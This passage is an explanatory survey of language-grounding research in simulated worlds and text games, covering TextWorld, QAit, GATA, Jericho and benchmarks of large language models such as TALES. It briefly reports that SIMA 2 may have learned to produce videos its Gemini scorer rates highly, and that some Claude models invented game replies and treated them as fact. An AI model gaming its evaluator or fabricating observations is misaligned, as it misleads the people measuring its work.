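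The grid result is surprising because the agent in the grid could see the entire room at every step, while the agent in the 3D room saw only what was in front of it. Yet the 3D agent generalised better. To find out why, the researchers gave the grid agent a small window that moved with it, and accuracy rose to 60%. This kept the agent in the same place in every image but also hid part of the room. To separate the two effects, they tried a moving window large enough to show everything, and accuracy was 64%. Hiding part of the room had therefore made no difference. The improvement came from the constant viewpoint, probably because "the object just ahead of me" looks similar wherever the agent is.

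Movement also helped. The researchers trained almost the same network as a classifier, to pick which of two objects in a still image matched the instruction, the left or the right. It scored 80% on new colour-shape pairs, compared with 100% for an agent that could walk around. An agent that approaches a red hat sees it from many distances and angles, so it trains on many more images for the same number of instructions.

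These experiments support the limited claim that, in a simulator, the form of the observations can affect generalisation even when the task and the words stay the same. They are less useful as evidence about the physical world, because all the rooms were artificial, and Hill and colleagues say they have no general theory of why the effect occurs.

### A name learned from one look

All these agents needed thousands of episodes to learn a word, but a child can sometimes attach a new word to an object after hearing it once. Psychologists call this *fast-mapping*. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) designed a task that an agent can solve only by fast-mapping.

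Each episode has two phases. In the first, the agent explores a room with three objects, and when it looks directly at one, a sentence such as "This is a dax" appears. The simulator then moves everything to new positions and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earns a reward of 1 for picking up the correct object and 0.1 for each object it visits in the first phase. The simulator reassigns the names every episode, so "dax" may mean a cup in one and a teddy bear in the next. Because the link between name and object is part of the world state for that episode only, the agent can't rely on long-term knowledge of the word and has to record the link when it appears. This makes the task a much better test of memory than the 2017 instructions.

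The researchers compared four kinds of memory. The first was an LSTM. The second was a differentiable neural computer, which adds an external store where each entry blends image and words. The third was a transformer that could look back over earlier steps. The fourth was their own design, which stores the words and the view from each step as a linked pair. When the agent reads "Pick up a dax", this network forms a query, finds the stored words most similar to it and retrieves the linked views, which here show what the agent was looking at when "This is a dax" appeared. The end-to-end memory network for bAbI worked similarly.

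They trained each design with and without an extra objective called reconstruction, which requires the network to reproduce the current image and words from its internal summary. Guessing succeeds 33% of the time.

| Memory | Reward only | Reward and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33% | 61% |
| Differentiable neural computer | 34% | 64% |
| Transformer | 32% | 98% |
| Linked words and views | 33% | 98% |

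As in the first experiment of 2017, the agents learned nothing from reward alone. Adding reconstruction improved the LSTM and the neural computer, but their results still varied a lot from run to run. Only the two designs that can look up a view by its words were reliable. When the researchers cut the memory from 1,024 steps to 100, about the length of an episode, the transformer fell to 73% while their own design stayed at 98%.

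After training on 20 or more objects, the agent could learn the names of new objects almost as well as those of familiar ones. An agent always trained with three objects per episode did worse with more, scoring about 70% with five and 50% with eight, although training with more objects reduced the problem. The agent also only partly extended names to other members of a category. When it learned a name from one object and then had to pick up a different object of the same kind, it scored 55%, or 88% if its training had included this kind of task.

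The agent could also combine a new name with words it had learned slowly. It followed instructions such as "put the dax on the bed" well above chance, even when it had practised new names only in lifting tasks. The main result was weaker in a DeepMind Lab version of the task, where guessing gives 50%. The agent with the linked memory averaged 80% on familiar objects and 65% on new ones, and only some of the five runs mastered the task.

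### Agents that already know the words

Few researchers now teach a 3D agent language from scratch. Most start with a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text and images, and train it to act. SIMA 1, a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games, learned language from scratch and understood only the words in its gameplay data. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. The team trained it first on recordings of people playing, together with ordinary Gemini training data, and then by reinforcement learning.

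Like the 2017 agent, SIMA 2 sees only the screen, not the game's internal state. It writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It has the general knowledge that the earlier agents lacked. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that this means the red one. It also follows instructions in French and German, although all its gameplay training was in English. Across its training games, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which it had not played in training, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

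Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The SIMA Team concluded that learning from text and images does not by itself produce competent action in a 3D world. These scores combine several abilities, so a model that understands a scene may still fail because it cannot steer through it with a keyboard. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, removed the need for keyboard control. Their four agents controlled their players by writing programs with Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. They finished the game in just over 27 hours, with 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, and without any training specific to Minecraft. Mineflayer also lets a program look up nearby blocks and the player's inventory, so the agents did not have to recognise them in an image. Their success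 is strong evidence of planning over a long period, but little evidence of grounding words in what a camera sees.

Pretraining makes language learning harder to study in a simulator, because tests there can still show whether an agent understands an instruction but no longer where that understanding came from. The 2017 agent that went to the striped ladder could only have learned "striped" in the simulator, whereas SIMA 2 may recognise a campfire in a new game because it learned the word from text and photographs, from gameplay, or from both.

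### Worlds without a record

A second problem is that commercial games do not usually give researchers access to their internal state, such as the record of whether the player picked up the wood. For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team could check success against the true state only in research environments and in the Minecraft tests. In the other games, they used software that reads messages on the screen, or asked five people to judge each video because individual judges did not always agree.

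A generated world may have no such record. Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, produces an explorable world from a written description or an image. The network predicts what the user should see next from what has appeared so far and what the user does, rather than storing a list of objects and drawing them. An early world of this kind, Oasis, imitated Minecraft by generating each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would find a completely new world on looking back. This cannot happen in an ordinary simulator, because a tree behind the player stays in the world state even when it is off screen.

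Newer models keep a scene coherent for longer. DeepMind told Engadget that Genie 2 often made errors well within a minute, while Genie 3 could run for several minutes before errors appeared (*Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*). *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced a version with sound and more natural human movement. Other Gemini models help keep its scenes coherent, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, but gen-ai.news reported that longer sessions still contain visible errors (*Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*, 2026).

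Making a generated world more consistent does not give researchers a record of its true state to check answers against. In a text game, in(key, box) is either true or false, so a player who guesses that the closed box holds a key is right or wrong before anyone opens it. In a generated world, there may be no fact about what the box holds until the network draws it open. If an agent puts a cup on a table, leaves and comes back to find it gone, a researcher without a record cannot easily tell whether the agent went to the wrong table or the network failed to redraw the cup.

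The reward also has to come from outside Genie 3. Google said in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from its actions. When the SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 inside Genie 3, they therefore had a Gemini model score each video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. They had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not seen in training.

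This is promising evidence that an agent can learn in worlds that nobody has programmed. But a Gemini model also gave the scores that measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to produce videos that Gemini scores highly. In DeepMind Lab, researchers could use the simulator to check which object the agent had touched.

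## TextWorld: text games generated from a logical state

TextWorld builds each game from a list of facts in logical notation and rules for changing them. A separate module turns the facts into the English that the player reads. Genie, by contrast, draws a world without keeping a list of what is in it. With TextWorld, a researcher can generate as many new games as an experiment needs.

### Facts that get used up

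Côté and colleagues based the form of TextWorld's rules on linear logic. Linear logic treats facts as resources that an inference uses up, whereas in ordinary logic the premises still hold after the inference. This suits a game because opening a fridge, for example, must remove the fact that it is closed.

Each rule lists the facts that must hold, the facts it removes and the facts it adds. Seven rules are enough for a kitchen with a fridge, a table and an apple. C stands for any container, S for any surface, F for any food and R for any room.

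| Rule | Must hold, and stays true | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| open C | at(player, R), at(C, R) | closed(C) | open(C) |
| close C | at(player, R), at(C, R) | open(C) | closed(C) |
| take F from C | at(player, R), at(C, R), open(C) | in(F, C) | in(F, inventory) |
| take F from S | at(player, R), at(S, R) | on(F, S) | in(F, inventory) |
| insert F into C | at(player, R), at(C, R), open(C) | in(F, inventory) | in(F, C) |
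| put F on S | at(player, R), at(S, R) | in(F, inventory) | on(F, S) |
| eat F | nothing further | in(F, inventory) | eaten(F) |

TextWorld's documentation calls a rule a template for an action. For example, "open C" is a rule, and replacing C with "fridge" gives the action "open fridge".

Suppose the fridge starts out closed with the apple inside. The facts at(player, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen) and at(table, kitchen) hold throughout, and the others change as follows:

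| Command | Facts about the fridge and the apple afterwards | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | closed(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | You are in a kitchen. There is a closed fridge here. You see a table, with nothing on it. |
| open fridge | open(fridge), in(apple, fridge) | You open the fridge. It contains an apple. |
| take apple | open(fridge), in(apple, inventory) | You take the apple from the fridge. |
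| eat apple | open(fridge), eaten(apple) | You eat the apple. Not bad. |

If the player types "take apple" first, the rule for taking does not apply, because open(fridge) is not on the list. The game prints a refusal and the state does not change.

The engine can also compute every state a game can reach. It applies every rule that fits the starting state, then every rule that fits each new state, and stops when no new states turn up. This kitchen has eight states, because the fridge is open or closed and the apple is in the fridge, in the player's inventory, on the table or eaten.

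### Maps, quests and sentences

The generator makes a map by taking a random walk over a grid and laying out rooms along the way. A smaller grid gives a more compact map, often with more loops. The generator then places objects in the rooms at random, and it can put portable ones inside or on top of other objects.

A quest is a sequence of commands that wins the game. The generator can build one forwards, by trying the actions available from the starting state and keeping only chains in which each action needs a fact that the previous action produced. "Open fridge, take apple, eat apple" qualifies because taking the apple requires an open fridge and eating it requires having it in hand. The generator also rejects chains that go in circles, such as repeatedly opening and closing the fridge. The facts that the last action adds, such as eaten(apple), become the winning condition.

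Building forwards is a slow way to get a particular ending, because the generator has to produce all the possible quests and then search them. It can instead start from the ending and work backwards:

1. The last action will be "eat apple", which needs an apple in the inventory. The generator creates an apple and gives it to the player.
2. The action before that will be "take apple". The generator creates an open fridge and moves the apple into it.
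3. The action before that will be "open fridge", so the generator closes the fridge. The game starts from this state.

The generator invents objects as the quest calls for them, and the player can always win, since the quest itself is a solution.

TextWorld generates its sentences with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with words. A typical template is "There is a [noun] here. It is [adjective]." The grammar also forms names from an adjective and a noun, such as "dusty cup". A key always shares its adjective with whatever it opens, so a red key opens the red chest. Côté and colleagues meant this as a hint for the player, but it also lets an agent pick the right key by matching the adjectives, even if it has learned nothing about locks.

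### Reward from the length of a plan

A standard game gives a reward only for winning. For the intermediate reward, TextWorld compares the length of its list of winning commands before and after each step. If Lₜ is the length after step t, the reward has the sign of

Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ

In the kitchen, the list starts with three commands. Opening the fridge cuts it to two, so the reward is positive. Closing the fridge brings it back to three and earns a negative reward, while looking around changes nothing and earns zero. When the player departs from the plan, the engine adds commands that reverse the effects. The resulting plan need not be the shortest.

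This reward is convenient for training, but it reveals part of the hidden state. If the apple is two rooms to the east, the agent gets a positive reward for walking east before any text has mentioned an apple. An agent could learn to follow these rewards in games it plays repeatedly and then have nothing to guide it in a new game without them.

### What an experimenter can set

Researchers can use all this machinery to make a game hard in one respect and easy in others. The main settings are these:

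- *The map.* The experimenter chooses the number of rooms and the size of the grid, and, according to TextWorld's documentation of its map generator, whether doors may be open, closed or locked.
- *The quest.* Its length can vary, and the instructions can spell out every step, give only the last one, or leave the player to work out the goal.
- *The vocabulary.* A "house" theme produces steam rooms and chilled sandwiches. A "basic" theme describes the same game with names such as "snack6" and "stand42", and with almost no variation in wording.
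- *The commands.* The player can type freely or choose from a list of commands that work in the current state.
- *The visible part of the state.* The options in TextWorld's code include the full list of facts, the facts that would win, the intermediate reward and a sequence of winning commands.

The "basic" theme is a useful control for what an agent already knows about kitchens, much like bAbI's scrambled English.

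### The first results

Côté and colleagues tested agents on two sets of games in 2018, before large language models. The first set contained 50 games that people wrote for human players, such as *Zork*. Two of the agents came from a text-game competition. One, from Brigham Young University (BYU), used word statistics to guess which verbs go with which nouns. The other, Golovin, combined a language model trained on fantasy books with commands collected from game solutions and tutorials. A third agent picked at random from a short list of commands, mostly directions.

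Each agent had 1,000 steps per game. No agent won any game, and many of the scores were zero. Some of the better scores were weak evidence of skill. All three agents got the same score in *Adventure* because the player starts with 36 points. The random agent did fairly well in *Detective*, which a player can finish mostly by walking around.

The other set, Treasure Hunter, consisted of generated games. The opening message names one of two objects somewhere on the map. Picking up the right one earns 1, picking up the wrong one earns −1, and either ends the game. Levels 1 to 10 have five rooms without doors, levels 11 to 20 have ten rooms and add closed doors and containers, and levels 21 to 30 have 20 rooms and add locks. The agents played 100 games at each level they were tested on, each game only once, so they could not memorise them. The average scores were:

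| Level | Random choice from working commands | BYU | Golovin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The comparison is unfair to BYU and Golovin because only the random agent had a list of commands that work. Those two agents mostly ran out of steps on the harder levels. The random agent ignored the instruction but still averaged 0.26 at level 30. If nearly all of its games ended in a choice, it picked up the right object in about 63% of them. The right object was probably often easier to reach than the wrong one. A positive score in Treasure Hunter therefore doesn't prove that an agent remembered, or even read, which object to find.

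### QAit: exploring to answer a question

Winning a game requires only the facts that matter for the quest. Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, removed the quest and asked about the world instead. In their task, QAit, an agent reads a question, explores a TextWorld house for up to 80 steps, and answers in one word. There are three types of question:

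- *Location.* "Where is the can of soda?" The answer is whatever holds it most directly, so "fridge" rather than "kitchen".
- *Existence.* "Is there a raw egg in the world?"
- *Attribute.* "Is ghargh edible?" The names are made up and change from game to game, so that an agent cannot rely on knowing that apples are edible.

For the last question, the agent has to find the ghargh, pick it up and try to eat it. Other attributes take more steps. To find out whether something is sharp, the agent must hold it and try to cut a piece of uncut food. Existence questions test for a belief state, because seeing one raw egg justifies "yes", but the agent must look in every room and container before it can justify "no".

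The researchers trained a neural network with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each possible command. During training, the agent earned one bonus for reaching new observations and another for stopping once it had enough information to answer. The simulator could compute the second bonus because it stored the facts about the game's world. The researchers trained agents on between one and 500 games, and also on an unlimited supply of new ones. They tested on 500 games that the agents had never played, with one question each.

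| Accuracy on new games | Location | Existence | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent trained on unlimited games | 28% | 69% | 51% |
| Reader given the text of a sufficient exploration | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the agent, people and guessing come from houses with a fixed map of six rooms. When the map also varied, people's score on attributes fell to 75%, though each human figure is an average over only three participants. The agent in the table used Rainbow, the most elaborate of the study's three versions of Q-learning.

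The third row comes from an ordinary reading-comprehension model. Yuan and colleagues recorded a walk through each house that was guaranteed to include the evidence, joined all the text into one document and gave it to the model with the question. Attribute questions were the easiest of the three types for this model, whereas the exploring agent did no better than chance on them. So the agent's main difficulty was finding the evidence rather than reading it. Its location answers also support this, since they were right every time it stopped with the object named on the screen.

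Agents trained on few games seemed to do much better during training. Those trained on ten games answered every attribute question correctly, but their average bonus for sufficient information was only about 0.06 out of 1. They had memorised which answer went with which game and question, and they scored about 52% on new games. Without the bonus, their perfect training scores could have been mistaken for understanding.

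The agent's design also prevented it from keeping a belief state, however long it trained. It had no memory of earlier rooms and chose its answer from the last screen of text, its last command and the game's reply. Yuan and colleagues suggested a structured memory as the next step.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of asking questions after exploration to agents built on language models. Its program turns TextWorld's facts into a quiz and checks each question against the agent's route. If the agent never entered the kitchen, the correct answer to a question about the apple there is that it cannot know. This grades the agent on its belief state, which is fairer than grading it on facts it had no chance to see.

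### GATA: a learned graph of beliefs

The following year, several of the QAit researchers built GATA (graph-aided transformer agent), an agent with a structured memory (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*). Any TextWorld state can be drawn as a graph in which the objects, rooms and conditions are points and the relations are labelled lines between them. For example, the fact in(apple, fridge) is a line labelled "in" from apple to fridge. GATA keeps such a graph as its estimate of the state.

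The graph is a block of numbers with 10 relations, 99 possible starting points and 99 possible end points, about 98,000 entries in all. Each lies between −1 and 1 and is supposed to give the strength of one relation. GATA starts with the names of the relations and objects but has to learn which relations hold. At each step it computes

Δgₜ = f(Gₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

hₜ = RNN(Δgₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Gₜ = d(hₜ)

Here Gₜ₋₁ is the old graph, Oₜ the new text and Aₜ₋₁ the last command. The functions f and d are learned, and RNN is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary h from step to step. The update serves the same purpose as the belief formula for a POMDP, but it is not guaranteed to give the right answer.

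GATA's training does not use the true graph. The researchers trained the updater on recorded play in one of two ways. In the first, another network reproduced the text Oₜ from the graph Gₜ and the last command. In the second, that network distinguished the real Oₜ from text taken from elsewhere in the recordings. Both tasks train the updater to put information about the screen into the graph. But the updater has just read Oₜ when it produces Gₜ, so neither task does much to train it directly to retain facts that are no longer on the screen.

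The researchers then froze the updater and used Q-learning to train a second module, which chooses commands. The games were about cooking. The player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients, and cuts and cooks them as instructed, earning a point for each correct step. Frying something that should be roasted ends the game. Levels 1 and 2 take place in a single room, levels 3 and 4 have several, and level 5 mixes all four. After training on 100 games per level, the agents earned these percentages of the possible points on new games:

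| What the agent used to choose commands | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 63 | 32 | 38 | 18 | 35 |
| Text and a recurrent memory | 59 | 31 | 37 | 21 | 27 |
| GATA: text and learned graph | 63 | 33 | 47 | 26 | 33 |
| Text and a graph from an updater trained on true graphs | 63 | 32 | 52 | 22 | 24 |
| True, complete graph | 95 | 95 | 70 | 37 | 53 |

Adhikari and colleagues report that GATA beat the agent with only the current text by 24.2% on average. This figure averages relative gains over five levels and two training-set sizes, and one gain accounts for much of it. With 20 training games, GATA scored 42 on level 3 against the text-only agent's 17, a gain of 150%, but did slightly worse than that agent on levels 4 and 5. Levels 1 to 4 also had only 20 test games each. The results suggest that the graph helps in games with several rooms, where memory should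 matter most, but the advantage was less consistent than the 24.2% average implies.

The agent with the true graph did far better, even in a single room. Its graph was accurate but also included facts that a player would have had to discover, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy and completeness each helped. With 20 training games, however, this agent scored 49% on level 1, below the text-only agent's 66%, because it still had to learn what to do with the facts.

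The result in the fourth row of the table is more surprising. The researchers had trained that updater on the true graphs to add and delete exact facts, but on average it helped less than GATA's own graph of intermediate values. Their explanation is that an updater working with definite facts carries each mistake forward, whereas a graph of intermediate values recovers more easily.

The researchers also compared GATA's graph with the true one directly, using a probe. They took pairs of things, such as the player and the kitchen, and trained a linear classifier to read from the graph which relations held between them, if any. The correct answers came from a graph of what the agent had observed so far, so the probe did not penalise GATA for things it had never seen. On new games it got these shares of the pairs right:

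| Source of the numbers | All pairs | Pairs with a relation |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 97% | 97% |
| GATA, trained to reproduce text | 78% | 70% |
| GATA, trained to recognise text | 75% | 65% |
| Recurrent memory without a graph | 72% | 61% |
| Random numbers | 49% | 0% |

GATA's graph thus contains a good deal of information about the state, but only somewhat more than an ordinary recurrent memory trained on the same data. The scores are also for single pairs, and the probe is far from recovering the whole state. If errors were independent, a probe that gets about 78% of pairs right would get 20 out of 20 right less than 1% of the time.

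GATA's belief graph is hard to interpret without a probe. The true graph has few connections, while GATA's has a value in nearly every position. Training never required the entry for "in", "apple" and "fridge" to mean that the apple is in the fridge, and Adhikari and colleagues say that some entries may reflect grammar instead. They describe the graphs as technically hidden states of a recurrent network.

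### What the rule book leaves out

TextWorld's rules are deterministic, so a command that works always has the same effect. In POMDP terms, every transition probability is 0 or 1. In the 2018 version, the world also changes only when the player acts. There are no other characters, and doors do not lock themselves. An apple that the player leaves on the table will still be there 50 steps later. A player can therefore keep a perfect belief state by writing down each fact when it appears and changing it only after a command. This takes memory, but the player never has to weigh probabilities, which Kaelbling and colleagues' robot must do. The player also doesn't have to track what others have done or believe, which even the small stories about Sally and the milk require.

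The original generator's quests are also simple. Each action depends on the one just before it, while a game written by a person may require the player to combine the results of several separate errands. The later cooking games are somewhat closer to this, since a recipe can call for three ingredients from different rooms.

TextWorld generates its text from templates. Yuan and colleagues count about 500 for rooms and objects, and combining them increases the number of possible descriptions. They argue, as Weston and colleagues did for bAbI, that simple language isolates the skill being tested. It does, but in both cases success on template sentences is weak evidence of skill with ordinary prose.

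The rules also limit what words can mean in these games. Under the seven kitchen rules, a player can take an apple, put it somewhere or eat it. The apple does not roll or rot, and a player who tries to throw it gets the same kind of refusal as one who types nonsense. Designers can add rules, but someone has to write each one. Some regularities come from the game's design rather than the world it imitates. In QAit, for example, every sharp object is portable, so an agent that fails to pick something up can correctly conclude that it is not sharp. Liu and colleagues list TextWorld's relatively simple maps and mechanics among the limits of their test.

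## What a high score in a text game shows

TextWorld's quests are short and its prose comes from templates. Games that people wrote for entertainment are longer and less regular, and a human player has to understand both the text and the world to get far in them. A program may not need that understanding, because it can score well by memorising what worked in earlier attempts or, if it is a language model, by recalling a solution from its training text.

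### Jericho: access to games written for people

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, which connects learning agents to existing text adventures such as *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The most readable part of these games' world state is the *object tree*, in which every object has a parent. If a lamp is in the living room, the living room is its parent. When the player picks the lamp up, the player becomes its parent, and the player's own parent is the current room. The tree is not a complete record, because some facts are stored elsewhere in the game's memory, and the games do not store a list of logical facts like TextWorld's.

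Jericho can also list the *valid actions*, the commands that would change the world at that moment. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands, but perhaps only a hundred are valid. To find them, Jericho saves the game, tries a command built from a template such as "put _ in _", checks whether the object tree has changed, then restores the game and tries the next command. The list helps an agent a great deal, but it also reveals part of the world state, since "unlock box" appears only if there is a locked box.

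Hausknecht and colleagues tested four agents on 32 games. An agent that chose at random from eleven basic commands earned 1.8% of the available points on average. NAIL, which has hand-written rules for mapping and handling objects, earned 4.9%. It attempted each game once, with no training on that game and no help from Jericho. The best agent, DRRN (deep reinforcement relevance network), earned 10.7%. It chose from the list of valid actions and trained on the same game it was scored on.

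### Playing with the words removed

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested whether DRRN made any use of what the text means. At each step, DRRN receives the game's last reply, a description of the room and a list of what the player is carrying. It then uses Q-learning, like the QAit agents, to choose among the valid actions. Small recurrent networks turn the texts into vectors, and similar sentences usually get similar vectors. The researchers compared this agent with three variants on 12 Jericho games:

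- *Location only.* The observation is just the name of the room, such as "Living Room". The commands are still in English.
- *Hashed text.* A hash function turns every observation and command into a number such as 0x103b, and each number selects a fixed random vector. The same text always gives the same vector, but changing one word gives an unrelated one. The agent can recognise a text it has met before and can tell nothing else about it.
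- *Inverse dynamics.* The agent reads normal text and has an extra training objective, which is to work out from two successive observations which command came between them. It also earns a bonus for exploring where it does this badly.

The final scores, averaged over three runs, were as follows for six of the games:

| Game (maximum score) | Normal text | Location only | Hashed text | Inverse dynamics |
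|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* (350) | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| *Zork III* (7) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *Detective* (360) | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 290 |
| *Deephome* (300) | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 57.6 |
| *Ludicorp* (150) | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| *Pentari* (70) | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| Mean share of maximum, all 12 games | 21% | 12% | 25% | 23% |

The hashed agent, which could not read, did worse than the normal agent only on *Zork I*. Its average was higher, but almost entirely because of *Pentari*, so it is safer to say that it matched the normal agent than that it beat it.

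The hashed agent managed this because it played the same game repeatedly. If command 0x16bb led to points after observation 0x103b, it would probably do so next time, and the agent only had to remember the pair. The location-only agent reached similar maximum scores on most games but could not repeat them reliably, since many different situations share a room name. When the researchers varied each game's random events from episode to episode, the normal, hashed and inverse-dynamics agents all averaged about 17%.

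The differences were clearer when the agents moved to another game. Yao and colleagues kept the text networks trained on *Zork I* and retrained the rest of each agent on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. The inverse-dynamics agent reached about 1 point out of 7, compared with 0.4 for the best agent trained on *Zork III* from scratch for ten times as long. The hashed agent reached about 0.3 and the normal agent scored lower, so what the normal agent had learned about reading in *Zork I* was less useful in *Zork III* than random codes.

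Yao and colleagues concluded that training and testing on the same game, with a short list of valid actions, rewards memorisation. They recommended testing on unseen games and making agents write their own commands. Their result does not extend to new games, where an agent that sees hashes instead of text would recognise almost nothing. The tests of QAit and GATA on new TextWorld games therefore rule out memorisation as the explanation for the agents' scores there.

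### Where the text does help

In a partial reply, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) separated two reasons an agent might need text: to remember what is no longer on the screen, and to recognise that two situations are alike. In six Jericho games where memory seemed to matter, they gave DRRN its normal text plus a meaningless code that summarised its location and the latest description of every room it had visited. The average score rose from 28% of the maximum to 36%. Replacing the code with an exact identifier of the true world state raised it only to 37%, so the code already gave nearly all the help that such an identifier could.

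The researchers then removed the networks that read text and kept the codes. The average fell to 21%, and to 22% with the true identifier. In *Zork I*, the agent with the true identifier dropped from 53.6 points to 6.3. Its identifier always distinguished the current state from every other, but two states that differed only in whether a window was open had unrelated codes, so the agent had to learn what to do in each one separately. The hashed agent of 2021 had partly avoided this problem because it hashed the reply, the room and the inventory separately, so two situations with the same inventory shared part of their code.

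Text therefore helped these agents generalise between similar situations, even within one game. But they too were trained and scored on the same game, and noticing that two descriptions share most of their words requires much less than understanding either.

### Language models in the same games

*Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) was an early test of how a language model plays a game without any practice on it. The broadest such test is now *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which contains 122 games from five collections: TextWorld, a faster version called TextWorldExpress, the household tasks of ALFWorld, the school science experiments of ScienceWorld, and 54 of Jericho's games. The model gets very little help beyond a prompt telling it to aim for the highest score, answer with one short phrase, and try the "help" command when stuck.

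In March 2026, the project page from Microsoft still had OpenAI's o3 at the top, with about 16% on the Jericho games. The latest version of the paper includes experiments up to October 2026. It gives these scores, in per cent:

| Player | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho, 100 commands | Jericho, 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 100 | 92 | 88 | 93 | 16 | |
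| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 95 | 22 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | | | 20 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | 25 | 67 |
| Following a walkthrough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 96 |

The generated games no longer separate the best models. A score of 25% on the Jericho games is better than it looks, because even a player who follows a walkthrough, a written list of winning commands, gets only 58% in 100 commands. Raising that limit did little for older models. When Cui and colleagues gave o3 1,000 commands in *Zork I*, its score rose only from 13% to 21%, still below the 29% that the walkthrough earns in 100. GPT-6 Astra gained much more from the extra commands, but it stayed about 30 points behind the walkthrough at every limit from 100 to 500.

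The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *BALROG* (2024) also tests language models on TextWorld, with a prompt that explains the form of the commands and some rules of the world. Cui and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their own TextWorld games with different prompts. The model scored 18% with their minimal prompt, 28% with BALROG's and 39% with a prompt that listed the valid actions at every step. TextWorld scores from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the prompts match.

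Part of the difference between models' scores comes from how well they follow instructions over many turns, rather than how well they understand the state of a world. All of these games require following instructions, and weak models often cannot do it. *TALES* includes versions of Simon Says, in which the model only has to repeat commands, either one at a time or from a list given at the start. A model's average on these games correlates at 0.79 with its score on the whole suite. A little of that correlation is built in, because nine of the suite's 122 tasks are Simon Says games, but it is still high for a task with no rooms, objects or hidden facts.

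A low score can also come from the interface. When asked to type a command as plain text, several Claude models often also wrote the game's reply, then more commands and replies, and later treated these inventions as fact. Claude Opus 4.8 invented game replies in 478 of the 1,100 responses that the researchers checked. Its average best score was 5% when it typed commands as plain text and 39% on the same games when it submitted each command through a software tool.

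### Remembered walkthroughs

Many of Jericho's games are famous, and their solutions are easy to find online. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first step in *Zork I* included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet referred to the danger of a grue, a monster that lives in the dark in *Zork*, before one had appeared in the game's text.

Most of these games are deterministic, so a model that recited a correct walkthrough could win without reading any of the game's replies. *Zork I* is harder to win this way because a thief appears at random. Cui and colleagues found that earlier models began a remembered sequence but went in circles after the first death or surprise, whereas GPT-6 Astra resumed the sequence and finished it. Resuming requires some state tracking, because the model has to work out which steps remain, but it takes far less exploration and puzzle-solving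 than a new player has to do.

It is hard to tell from scores alone how much a model relies on recall. GPT-6 Astra averaged 86% on *Zork I* with 500 commands but only 10% on *Sorcerer*, which takes under 300 with a walkthrough. The model may not remember the solution to *Sorcerer*, or it may remember it and fail to carry it out. Researchers could investigate this by adapting the blindfold experiment, hiding the game's replies from the model and measuring how much of its score remains.

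*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on recall. It tested models on 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. The models had up to 500 commands and could return to any earlier point in the game. The study measured progress by checkpoints in the story, because a game's own points often reward exploration rather than progress towards the end. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, averaged 38% without help and 70% when its input included the official hint booklets. If it had been able to recall and use full solutions, the hints would have added little. GPT-5 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence of how much its successors remember.

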